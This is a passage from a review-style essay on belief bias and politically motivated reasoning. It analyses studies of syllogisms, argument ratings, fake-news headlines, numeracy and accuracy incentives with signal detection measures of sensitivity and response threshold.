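A threshold shift alone can make people seem better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. Researchers usually compare the two differences and conclude that the ability itself has changed. Suppose a judge's sensitivity (d′) is 0.87 for both kinds of conclusion, but her threshold is −0.68 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. She accepts 87% of valid and 60% of invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and 67% and 33% when it isn't. The differences are 27 and 34 points, although her ability is the same, and all four rates are within about a point of those observed. The difference is smaller for believable conclusions because she already accepts most valid arguments at the higher threshold, so lowering it raises her acceptance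 of invalid arguments more.

Which measure is right depends on how the two acceptance rates change together as people become readier to say "valid". Subtraction is right if they rise by equal amounts, so that plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Signal detection theory predicts a curve. Dube and colleagues found a curve when they used people's confidence in each answer to estimate the rates at several thresholds.

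They also produced a similar pattern with abstract problems, whose conclusions people had no prior beliefs about. Half the problems were valid, but people were told beforehand that either 85% or 15% were. Researchers often compare accuracy when logic and belief agree with accuracy when they conflict. Rotello and Heit calculate these scores by treating the group who expected mostly valid problems as if they had seen believable conclusions, and get 74% for agreement and 44% for conflict. Algebraically, the difference between the two scores always equals the difference in how often people say "valid" to believable and unbelievable conclusions, so it measures readiness to accept conclusions rather than skill at judging validity.

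Critics replied that the graph is a straight line when people answer "valid" or "invalid" without rating their confidence. In that case, subtraction is the right measure, and people do reason worse about conclusions they believe.

The 1983 results are also harder to explain by a threshold shift than the 2010 ones. In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, d′ works out at about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, and in the third at 0.9 and 1.6. A shift alone could produce these figures only if valid arguments varied 1.6 to 2 times as much as invalid ones in how convincing they seemed. The 2010 figures require a ratio of only 1.2. Such unequal variation is possible, as Stanislaw and Todorov warned, but Evans and colleagues didn't collect the confidence ratings needed to check for it.

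Later studies mostly favour the threshold shift. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tested whether a believable conclusion lowers the threshold or makes the argument seem stronger. When they showed believable and unbelievable conclusions to separate groups, only the first explanation predicted a shift, and they found one, with no change in sensitivity. Rotello and Heit mention a 2013 study by Trippas and colleagues that found a consistent threshold shift. It also found an effect on accuracy in some conditions, such as when the problems were complex and people had unlimited time.

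The dispute affects whether the influence of belief can be corrected. If belief only moves a judge's threshold for calling an argument valid, her answers still contain as much information about which arguments are valid, and someone who knew the size of the shift could correct for it. If belief makes her worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, some of that information is lost and no correction to her answers can recover it.

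### Arguments about spanking and the death penalty

Most arguments outside logic textbooks are not valid in this strict sense. They give reasons that make a conclusion more likely, and people can reasonably disagree about how much. Edwards and Smith asked students to rate the strength of such arguments, such as the argument that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be executed. They told the students to judge only how well the premise supported the conclusion, and to ignore whether they agreed with it.

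On five of the seven issues, the students rated arguments against their beliefs about half as strong as arguments supporting them. They had stated their beliefs four to six weeks earlier, so they weren't just trying to be consistent with a recent answer. The two exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which the students said they knew relatively little about.

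Edwards and Smith explain the difference with their disconfirmation model. Reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits them, the reader judges it more or less at face value. If it conflicts with them, she deliberately searches her memory for evidence against the premise or the conclusion, then combines what she finds with her other impressions of the argument. Because she only searches when an argument conflicts with her beliefs, she finds more objections to such arguments, even if they are no worse than the ones she agrees with.

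Their second experiment tried to keep knowledge constant. They gave 212 students at Brown University a quiz about the death penalty and recruited those with average scores who clearly supported or opposed it. The 85 who took part read the argument about executing the innocent. Supporters of the death penalty listed an average of 5.2 thoughts about the argument, and opponents listed 3.5. Supporters with strong feelings rated it lowest and raised the most objections, though they often repeated the same objection in different words.

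This suggests that feelings matter as well as knowledge. But the quiz measured how much students knew, and two students with the same score could each have learned mostly facts that favour their own side.

Searching longer for flaws doesn't necessarily make a reader better at finding real ones. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, tested this by measuring sensitivity and threshold separately. Each argument was a single sentence about whether spanking works or whether television violence causes real violence. The reason supported the claim in half of the arguments and was irrelevant in the rest. One irrelevant reason was that television violence does no harm because most characters in violent programmes are male. Students had to accept an argument if its reason supported its claim and reject it otherwise.

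In three experiments, with 40, 118 and 173 students, thresholds were higher for incongruent claims than for congruent ones, but sensitivity did not differ. In the second experiment, students with no firm view were no better at the task than the others. Students who scored higher on questions from a law school admissions test were more sensitive, but their thresholds shifted about as much as everyone else's. So if these students looked harder for flaws in arguments they disagreed with, they must have rejected more good arguments along with the bad ones.

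### Belief against quality in political arguments

The arguments people read online are usually longer than a sentence. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, used short paragraphs about contested political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, that private prisons are badly run, and that further gun control laws are unnecessary. Participants first rated how true they thought each of eight claims was, then read one argument for or against each claim and rated its quality.

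The good arguments gave strong evidence, either statistics or an explanation of causes. One example was that the gun homicide rate in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 comparable rich countries. The bad arguments restated the claim in other words or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. The researchers first had 49 people compare good and bad versions side by side to check that the good ones seemed better (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*).

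In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but whether they agreed with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think those beliefs were relevant. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, but the order made no difference.

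The third experiment compared two kinds of bad argument. Some appealed to authority, for example by citing President Biden's support for abortion rights. Others were inconsistent, giving evidence for the conclusion, then evidence against it, then more evidence for it. Participants preferred the inconsistent arguments to the appeals to authority.

On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments contained nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that left-leaning and right-leaning participants each still rated the version that matched their politics higher. This is some of the clearest evidence in these studies, because differences in how good the arguments' evidence was can't explain why the two groups disagreed.

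In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 above appeals to authority on a six-point scale. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about 0.33 points, or 1.95 from one end to the other.

These figures compare the largest possible effect of belief with the effect of the particular bad arguments the researchers wrote, and worse arguments would have made quality look more important. The difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority has about the same effect as four and a half steps of belief, and the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one has about the same effect as two and a half. Quality therefore affects judgements more than belief does among people with mild opinions, but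 less among those who are certain.

Appeals to authority can be reasonable, since a trustworthy expert's support is evidence. Deans-Browne and colleagues leave open whether people's beliefs also affect which authorities they trust. If they do, a supporter of abortion rights might have reason to find Biden's endorsement more convincing than an opponent would.

Belief may affect ratings because an argument that fits readers' beliefs reminds them of other evidence they know, which they then credit to the argument. If so, they should later misremember things they already knew as part of what they had read. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, gave 112 people a surprise memory test and found no such general pattern. Belief again affected ratings, shifting them by 1.2 points from one end of its range to the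 other, while quality shifted them by 0.68.

The finding has held up so far, but the same researchers have done most of the testing. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, by the original group. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) report in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* that 840 British adults also rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants.

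It is less clear whether belief affects how well people tell good political arguments from bad ones. In the two experiments with exact figures, the gap between good and bad arguments was about the same size whatever participants believed. But in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann divided the ratings in an earlier dataset into "good" and "bad", applied signal detection theory, and found that participants were better at telling good arguments from bad ones the more strongly they believed the claims. Studies using logic problems usually find the reverse.

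The two analyses can disagree because the first compares average ratings, while sensitivity (d′) also depends on how much ratings vary. If strong believers rated arguments more consistently, the same average gap would give them a higher d′. Deans-Browne and Singmann say it is unclear which analysis is right. Belief raises or lowers the threshold in all of these studies, but its effect on sensitivity changes direction from one study to the next.

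### Asking a judge to score only the reasoning

Telling judges to score the reasoning and ignore the conclusion may not remove belief bias, which persisted in three studies that gave similar instructions. Edwards and Smith gave their students almost exactly that instruction, Wolfe and Kurby asked only whether the reason supported the claim, and Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked for objectivity. None of these studies included a group without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat. The closest test is the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, which had the strictest wording. Its students accepted believable conclusions about 50 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones, compared with 65 and 39 points in the first two experiments, so the wording made no obvious difference.

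Changing what the judge reads first might work better. Lambell, Evans and Handley, in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, note that in the 1983 recordings, belief had the most influence when students began by talking about the conclusion, and students reasoned better when they began with the premises. A judge could therefore read the reasons before the conclusion. But Edwards and Smith showed the premise first, on a separate screen, and still found a large bias. Someone who reads the premise that innocent people may be executed can guess that the conclusion will oppose the death penalty.

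If the instruction doesn't work, judges mark down a bad argument for a true but incongruent claim both because the argument is bad and because the claim conflicts with their beliefs. Using figures from Deans-Browne and colleagues, the table shows how far below a good congruent argument a participant with the most extreme beliefs on the scale would rate each other kind.

| | Congruent | Incongruent |
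|---|---|---|
| Good argument | 0 | −1.95 |
| Inconsistent argument | −0.79 | −2.74 |
| Appeal to authority | −1.45 | −3.40 |

Together, the penalties for bad reasoning and an incongruent conclusion can lower an argument's score by 3.4 of the 5 points between the bottom and top of the scale. The penalties seem to add rather than multiply. A bad argument didn't lose more when its conclusion was incongruent, as it should have if people found more of the real flaws in arguments they disliked. The judge is right to take marks off for bad reasoning if she is scoring reasoning. But she takes the other 1.95 points off for the conclusion, and if she later combines her score with her prior to decide what to believe, she counts the prior twice, as Lord and colleagues thought their students had.

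A good argument for a truth that conflicts with someone's beliefs doesn't always make up for the penalty. By the same figures, a participant with extreme beliefs would rate an inconsistent argument for a falsehood that fits their beliefs 1.16 points above a good argument for a truth that conflicts with them. A participant whose beliefs are only one step from neutral would rate the good argument 0.14 points higher. However, these participants read each argument alone, and in a debate the other side could point out the inconsistency.

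## Does thinking harder narrow the gap or widen it?

If judges go wrong because they don't think enough, more thought should help them with claims on either side. If Kahan is right, it should help them defend their own side, and the ablest reasoners should be the furthest apart. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, call these the classical reasoning account and motivated System 2 reasoning. (System 2 is a common name for slow, deliberate thought.)

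### One table with two labels

The best-known evidence for Kahan's prediction comes from Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In spring 2013 they tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant also read a table of results from a fictional study. For some, the study was about a cream for skin rashes. For others, it was about whether banning concealed handguns made crime rise or fall. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the gun problem with these figures:

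| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In one table that Kahan and colleagues showed participants, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so gun control went with less crime. They chose the numbers so that participants would reach the opposite conclusion if they compared 223 only with the 75 gun-control cities where crime fell, or only with the 107 cities without gun control where it rose. For half the participants, they swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. Across all versions, 59% of participants answered wrongly.

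On the skin cream data, politics made no difference, and about 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. On the gun ban data, only 57% of that group did. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three. The table shows how much more often the higher scorers read the gun ban data correctly.

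| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer conflicts with their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

Neither figure in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. As a result, the gap between partisans who would welcome the right answer and those who wouldn't was wider at high numeracy (45 points) than at low numeracy (25 points).

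Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people stop thinking. A quick look at the table always suggests the wrong answer. A participant who likes that answer accepts it, while one who doesn't looks again, but can find the mistake only if she is good with numbers. This resembles the disconfirmation bias that Taber and Lodge found with arguments. Their explanation also implies that numerate partisans were no worse than others at reading unwelcome data, but didn't benefit there from an ability that helped them elsewhere.

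Prior beliefs could produce the same pattern, since people have good reason to check their arithmetic when an answer surprises them. The experiment provides some evidence for this. People of average politics and numeracy did 26 points better when the right answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected such a ban to fail. If so, expectation affected answers about as much as politics did among the less numerate.

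### What the replications left

The estimate that the gap grew by 20 points had a margin of error of 16 points either way. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, report that one independent team, in Australia, reproduced the pattern, while six failed to and three got mixed results. One of the failed replications, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), gave 1,114 participants similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans did equally well whichever conclusion the data supported.

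Kahan and his colleague Ellen Peters replied that replications might fail because they used small samples of people who weren't typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel chosen at random to represent the country. They first checked with one of the original researchers that this panel would meet the objection. They kept the original numbers but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

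Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numerate participants also did better, but by about the same amount for welcome and unwelcome answers (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, political fit made less difference among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), though chance could explain the contrast (p = 0.09). Only the taxation result resembled the original, and it wasn't statistically significant either.

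Thinking harder probably doesn't widen the gap as a general rule, but politics does have an effect. That effect fell only slightly, to 8.1 points, when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the topic. Fit with those beliefs added another 6 points. The small drop is some evidence of a political motive, although a survey question about prior beliefs can't capture everything a participant knows.

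### Seven seconds or as long as you like

Experiments that change how long people think give more direct evidence than comparisons of numerate people with others. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge news headlines under time pressure while holding something else in mind. According to Ross and colleagues' summary, this made people believe more false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured. But Gawronski and colleagues point out that the false headlines always came from dubious sources and the true ones from mainstream sources. Extra thought may only have reminded people to look at the source.

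In their second experiment, Gawronski and colleagues showed 361 Democrats and Republicans headlines without their sources and asked whether each was true. Half had seven seconds per headline and had to give their first reaction. The rest had unlimited time and instructions to read carefully and think before answering. Across the whole experiment, which also included people who decided whether to share headlines, participants with unlimited time took about four minutes longer, or roughly four seconds more per headline.

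Extra time raised sensitivity (d′) by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). It had no significant effect on the partisan congruence shift, b (p = 0.39). When judgements and sharing decisions were pooled, the unhurried participants also had a slightly higher threshold for headlines of both kinds.

The reported statistics don't rule out a change in b of up to a third of its size, but they make it unlikely that a few seconds' thought removes most of the bias or doubles it.

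Ludwig and Sommer (2024), in *Mindsets and politically motivated reasoning about fake news*, tried to change how people thought rather than how long they thought. Before judging 18 headlines, some of their 497 American participants listed the pros and cons of a personal decision they hadn't yet made, which was meant to put them in a deliberative frame of mind. The exercise didn't change how much they favoured headlines that matched their politics, though it may have made them more sceptical overall. This is a weaker test than giving people extra time, because someone who has just thought hard about a personal decision may not think hard about a headline.

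### Reflective people in larger samples

Most false headlines in these studies are far-fetched, which may leave clever partisans little room to defend them. Ross and colleagues therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which describe real events in a misleading way. One was about Trump saying "stupid things" on Fox that prosecutors used against him within two hours. In two samples totaling 1,973 Americans, some participants judged whether each headline described a real event accurately and without bias. Reflective participants were no more likely than others to judge misleading headlines that suited their politics accurate and unbiased, and they were usually better at telling true headlines from misleading ones.

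Sultan and colleagues pooled 31 experiments and found a larger congruence effect among analytical thinkers. The effect of congruence on the threshold averaged 0.29, and it was 0.16 larger (95% interval 0.09 to 0.24) for judges who were two standard deviations higher in analytical thinking. Those judges also had a d′ that was 0.66 higher. The table applies these figures to two judges, one a standard deviation below average in analytical thinking and one a standard deviation above, and compares headlines one standard deviation on either side of average congruence.

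| | Less analytical judge | More analytical judge |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| b | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Congruent falsehoods accepted | 40% | 24% |
| Incongruent truths accepted | 65% | 67% |

The more analytical judge is more biased, but truth's lead over falsehood is much bigger with her, at 43 points instead of 25. Nearly all of the improvement comes from rejecting falsehoods that fit her politics. She is hardly any better at accepting truths that conflict with her politics, because her larger bias and greater general wariness cancel most of the benefit of her higher d′.

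Her larger bias also needs explaining, because a judge who gets better at recognising truth should rely less on priors and stakes. The formula for an ideal judge's threshold divides the terms for both by d′. If the two judges had the same priors and stakes, the more analytical one's b would be about 0.12, not 0.37. Analytical people may have stronger priors, care more about politics, or be better at seeing which party a headline helps. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the effect because it is modest and large studies designed to find something similar haven't found it.

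Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits in 274 American partisans who judged political headlines, and in 222 mostly British people who judged claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection correlated with d′ at 0.30 in the first group and 0.32 in the second. Their correlations with b were 0.11 and −0.12, neither significant. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinions, showed much the same pattern. This is surprising because some psychologists define it as a set of habits for avoiding the bias that b measures.

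Hubeny and colleagues expected ten of the 15 traits to predict b, some because of motives and others because of strong or weak priors. None did so reliably in both studies. People with a strong need to belong, who should be more biased on the identity view, were slightly less biased in both, though this difference disappeared after controls for party or attitude to vaccines. People's scores on b were reasonably consistent from one set of claims to another, so b isn't mostly noise. Some judges are more one-sided than others for reasons these questionnaires didn't pick up.

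### Harder questions and stronger opinions

In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a difficult news quiz about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. The science questions covered public health and controversial or conspiratorial claims. Participants then took the quiz again and could change their answers after seeing a report on each item that was informative but sometimes wrong.

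People who did better on a test of abstract reasoning, or had more education, gave more correct answers, including when those answers conflicted with their views. But everyone was right more often when the truth fit their views, and overall this gap was no smaller among people with higher scores or more education. The gap was so large that a person would have to go from very low to very high on both measures to improve by about as much.

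A simple model in the paper helps explain why ability can improve accuracy without curing bias. A respondent gets a value of 1 from a correct answer that suits her, 1 − v from a correct answer that doesn't, and nothing from a wrong answer. Suppose true and false items are equally common, and her reading of the evidence, which is right with probability q, favours the unwelcome answer. That answer is then worth q(1 − v) to her on average, and the welcome one is worth 1 − q. She gives the welcome answer whenever:

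q < 1/(2 − v)

If v is 0.5, she needs to be more than 67% sure before she gives an answer she dislikes. An able person is that sure on more questions, so she gives more unwelcome correct answers. On a very hard question hardly anyone is that sure, so most people give the answer they prefer. Cefala and colleagues did find more bias in their quiz than earlier researchers found with easier news. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, likewise found that ideological bias in reading numerical data dropped when they simplified the problem.

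The model assumes that more able people don't care more than others which answer turns out to be right. On the science questions they apparently did, since educated participants had stronger opinions there. More educated participants were no better at telling true from false on these questions, and the gap between welcome and unwelcome truths was larger among them. Participants who scored higher on abstract reasoning were also more one-sided about changing their answers after seeing the reports. In the model, raising v from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the certainty needed for an unwelcome answer from 67% to 83%, which a modest gain in accuracy wouldn't offset.

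### When more thought helps the truth

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "the gap" can mean either the distance between opposing partisans or how much more people believe congruent falsehoods than incongruent truths. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) found some evidence that by December 2020, Americans with more knowledge and better reasoning skills were more politically divided than others. Yet in both parties, such people believed fewer falsehoods about the virus. Two groups can move further apart while both become more accurate, if one improves faster.

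Thinking harder helps incongruent truths compete with congruent falsehoods only if it raises discernment (d′) by more than it raises bias (b). In Gawronski and colleagues' experiment, extra time raised d′ and left b roughly unchanged, which helps the truth. In Kahan and colleagues' original data, numeracy helped when the correct answer was welcome but made little difference when it was unwelcome, as if b had risen by about as much as d′. On Cefala and colleagues' science questions, education increased bias without improving discernment.

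Even when thinking harder helps, it may only make incongruent truths as persuasive as congruent falsehoods. In Hubeny and colleagues' political study, the average d′ was 0.52 and the average b was 0.66, so congruent falsehoods had a small advantage. If scores varied about as much in Gawronski and colleagues' experiment, extra time raised d′ there by roughly 0.15, which would be just enough to remove that advantage. On vaccines, incongruent truths already had the advantage for the average participant, with a d′ of 1.21 and a b of 0.90.

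Thinking harder can't raise d′ much if the judge has nothing to check a claim against, or if someone has designed a falsehood to survive checking. It could also raise b if the judge decides when to think, since she may stop as soon as she reaches an answer she likes. Gawronski and colleagues asked participants who weren't rushed to think carefully about every headline, welcome or not, which may be why the extra effort didn't make them more partisan. Without that instruction, a judge with unlimited time might think hard mainly about the claims she hopes are false.

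## Separating loyalty from knowledge

Because Democrats and Republicans differ in knowledge as well as loyalty, researchers have tested in other ways whether loyalty itself affects judgement. Some have assigned loyalties at random, some have sent people messages that prior knowledge can't help them judge, and others have paid people to be right.

### Team Spain and Team Greece

For *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test that appeared to place each of them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had actually assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged statements that flattered one country or the other, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

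Some participants will have known more about Spain than others, but random assignment spread them evenly across the teams, and both teams judged the same statements. If Team Spain is more likely than Team Greece to believe the statement about Nobel Prizes, being on the team must be part of the reason.

In two experiments with 1,411 participants, people had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their team than for accepting statements that didn't, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

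So differences in knowledge can't be the only source of the congruence shift. But random assignment doesn't rule out every explanation other than a motive. Participants who have just joined a team may guess what the researchers are looking for and play along. A participant who trusts the test might also infer that Spain is probably an admirable place because the test matches people like her with it. Her premise would be bad, but she could reach that conclusion without wanting it to be true.

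The size of the shift between such teams would not carry over directly to politics. A team that someone joined a few minutes ago gives her no friends and no sense of being morally right, so a political party should affect her more. But most Americans know little about Spanish and Greek achievements, and loyalty may influence people more when they know few facts that contradict it.

In *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, Kim kept people's real parties and varied their motive by randomly making some of them feel adversarial. In two survey experiments, these partisans were more dismissive of unwelcome information and disagreed more with their opponents after both sides considered the same information. Because the assignment was random, they were on average as knowledgeable as the other partisans.

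### Messages with nothing to learn from

Thaler used real parties and real political questions, but arranged matters so that what people already knew was no help. One question said that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016. It had three steps:

1. The participant gives her median estimate, a figure that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low.
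2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News always tells the truth and Fake News never does. The source says whether the answer is greater or less than her figure, but she doesn't know which source it is.
3. She rates the chance that the message came from True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10.

Accurate estimates and ratings improved her chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose she answers 56 and the message says "greater". By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the true rate is above 56. True News would send this message if it is, and Fake News would send it if it isn't, so the message is equally likely from either. If p is the chance she gave True News beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives:

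chance of True News after "greater" = (p × 0.5) / (p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5) = p

The same is true of "less", so neither message should change her opinion of the source. A Republican who answered 70 and a Democrat who answered 45 are in the same position, because each receives a message about her own estimate, which already reflects whatever she knows about crime.

Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in 2018. The 897 participants who preferred one party to the other thought that messages favouring their own party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other. They trusted messages favouring their own party about 4 points more than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and messages favouring the other party about 5 points less. The main results held when he repeated the experiment a year later.

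The table shows eight of the nine political questions and the message that Thaler expected Democrats to prefer.

| Question | Correct answer | Message that suits Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| US murders and manslaughters per million in 2016 (54 in 2008) | 53 | Less |
| Share of Americans born into the poorest fifth in 1980–85 who left it as adults | 64.9% | Less |
| Call-back rate for job applicants with Black-sounding names (9.65% for White-sounding names) | 6.45% | Less |
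| Girls' average maths grade (3.04 for boys) | 3.15 | Greater |
| Violent crimes per 100,000 Germans in 2017, after Syrian refugees arrived (224.0 in 2014) | 228.2 | Less |
| Share of scientists who say climate change is mostly due to humans | 87% | Greater |
| Homicides a year in Australia after its 1996 gun law (319.8 before) | 318.6 | Less |
| Republicans as a share of journalists who support either main party | 19.8% | Greater |

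The ninth topic was how well one party's supporters had done in the study itself, given the other party's score. The gap in trust was significant on eight of the nine topics, including the first seven in the table. The gap also grew with partisanship. Thaler's statistical model implies a gap of about 4 points among people who rate the two parties equally and about 14 among those who give one party the highest rating and the other the lowest.

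Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points, on the political questions but not on the neutral ones. A Republican who wants to believe that murder rose under Obama will probably guess too high at first. True News then tells her the answer is lower, which she doesn't want to hear, while Fake News tells her it is higher. True messages were therefore at a disadvantage, though the experiment gave participants nothing else to judge them by.

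The design works only if people's figures are their medians. Suppose a participant's figure is slightly off, and she actually thinks there is a chance q that the answer lies on the side her party would like. If she considers the two sources equally likely, she should give a welcome message a chance q of being true and an unwelcome one a chance of 1 − q. These differ by 9.1 points when q is only about 55%. So a small error could produce the whole result without any motive, provided that people usually erred in the same direction.

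They might do so by giving a less extreme figure than they believe. Thaler replies that if people shaded their estimates towards the average guess, they should also have trusted Fake News more on neutral questions. He concedes that the second screen might make people think harder, which might move them towards their party's view. He found that they spent equally long on welcome and unwelcome messages, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since they could have thought harder about both.

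Participants might also have answered to show support for their party. The bonus did little to discourage this, because someone who shaded every rating by 4.5 points in her party's favour would lose only about 0.2 of the 100 points available for each. Thaler's best evidence against this explanation comes from the half of participants who could revise their estimates after the message. They were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Someone who only wanted to make a political statement could have done so with her first estimate and would have had no reason to revise it.

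### Paying people to be right

Partisans sometimes give survey answers they don't believe, which political scientists call cheerleading. A Democrat might say an embarrassing story about a Democratic senator is false even though she believes it. Paying her for correct answers gives her a reason to be honest and to try harder, but no new information about the senator.

In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, researchers offered some participants up to a dollar for judging 16 political headlines correctly. They measured bias as the number of headlines a participant accepted that favored their own side, minus the number they accepted that favored the other side. In the first experiment, payment reduced this bias from 1.91 to 1.31, or by 31%, and belief in true headlines favoring the other side rose from 38% to 52%. In the pooled data from all four experiments, payment also slightly increased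 belief in true headlines favoring participants' own side, but had no significant effect on belief in false headlines.

In the second experiment, some participants also earned money for predicting which headlines their own party would like, before judging each headline's accuracy. Participants paid only for accuracy accepted an average of 3.0 more true headlines than false ones, compared with 2.4 more for those paid for both tasks. Thinking about what their party would like therefore seems to undo some of the benefit of wanting to be right.

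Paying participants a dollar couldn't give them knowledge they lacked, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the part of the bias that disappeared. But participants knew that fact-checkers' verdicts would decide who got paid. A Republican could have marked a *New York Times* story as true because she expected fact-checkers to do so, without believing it herself. The researchers therefore tried asking participants to be accurate without paying them, and promised them feedback on their answers. This raised belief in incongruent truths from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% with payment. That makes guessing the fact-checkers' verdicts for money a less likely explanation, although these participants also knew that someone would mark their answers.

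Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, argue that such experiments overstate how much belief is insincere, because they use stories already in the news. People often know whether these stories are true and may admit it for money. Stein and colleagues took 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, which few people would have seen, and reversed half of them. The first study had 350 participants, who either gained or lost 10 cents for judging each statement correctly or incorrectly, or received a flat fee. The second had 402 participants and a stake of $1.50. The table shows the percentage of statements participants accepted.

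| | Congruent truths | Congruent falsehoods | Incongruent truths | Incongruent falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, flat fee | 68.1 | 52.1 | 40.0 | 26.2 |
| Study 1, 10 cents | 65.8 | 41.8 | 46.5 | 25.2 |
| Study 2, flat fee | 63.1 | 51.2 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Study 2, $1.50 | 64.3 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 22.5 |

Without payment for accuracy, participants in both studies accepted congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths. In the first study, a ten-cent payment narrowly reversed this, raising signal detection sensitivity (d′) from about 0.4 to 0.6 and reducing the congruence shift (b) from about 0.7 to 0.5. In the second study, participants still accepted congruent falsehoods more often despite a larger payment, with a d′ of about 0.5 and a b of about 0.6. Stein and colleagues calculate that payment removed 33.5% of the bias in the first study and 21.6% in the second. The remaining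 bias in the second study cost participants an average of $7.20 each.

A third study by Stein and colleagues, with 592 people, tested whether people rely on their politics only when they are unsure. Rejecting a statement always paid nothing. In the strictest version, accepting a true statement earned 50 cents and accepting a false one cost $1.50, so it paid to accept a statement only if one was more than 75% sure of it. This should have removed most of the political bias if participants had relied on politics only when unsure. It reduced the bias by only 39% for true statements and 44% for false ones, so many participants seem to have been confident in their mistakes.

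The headline experiments and Stein and colleagues' studies found similar effects of payment, which removed about 30% of the bias for familiar news and between 22% and 34% for unfamiliar research. Their conclusions differ more than these results do because one team emphasises the bias that payment removed and the other emphasises the larger share that remained.

Familiarity may better explain which answers changed. Most true headlines came from outlets that participants would recognise, and some participants may have already seen the stories. Partisans who suspected that an unwelcome story was true could therefore act on that suspicion when money was at stake. They had no such clue with unfamiliar findings, and payment mainly made them treat the two sides a little more evenly, accepting more incongruent truths and fewer congruent falsehoods. Removing the sources from the headlines tested part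 of this explanation. The effect of payment appeared smaller without them, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Bias that persists when people are paid for correct answers is probably sincere, but sincere beliefs can come from loyalty as well as knowledge. According to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people don't notice the influence of their wishes. If so, even someone who badly wants the money can't correct for it. Stein and colleagues' participants may also have held relevant beliefs about a topic such as immigration before they read a new finding about it. Payment can therefore reveal insincere answers, but it can't show whether the remaining bias comes from people's wishes or their knowledge.

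### Party or values

People may reject a political claim because of their values, not only to protect their party. Someone might reject a claim about refugees because she cares about tradition, whichever party makes it. These motives are hard to separate in the United States, where party and values are closely linked. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, tried to separate them in Germany, where people with similar values may support different parties.

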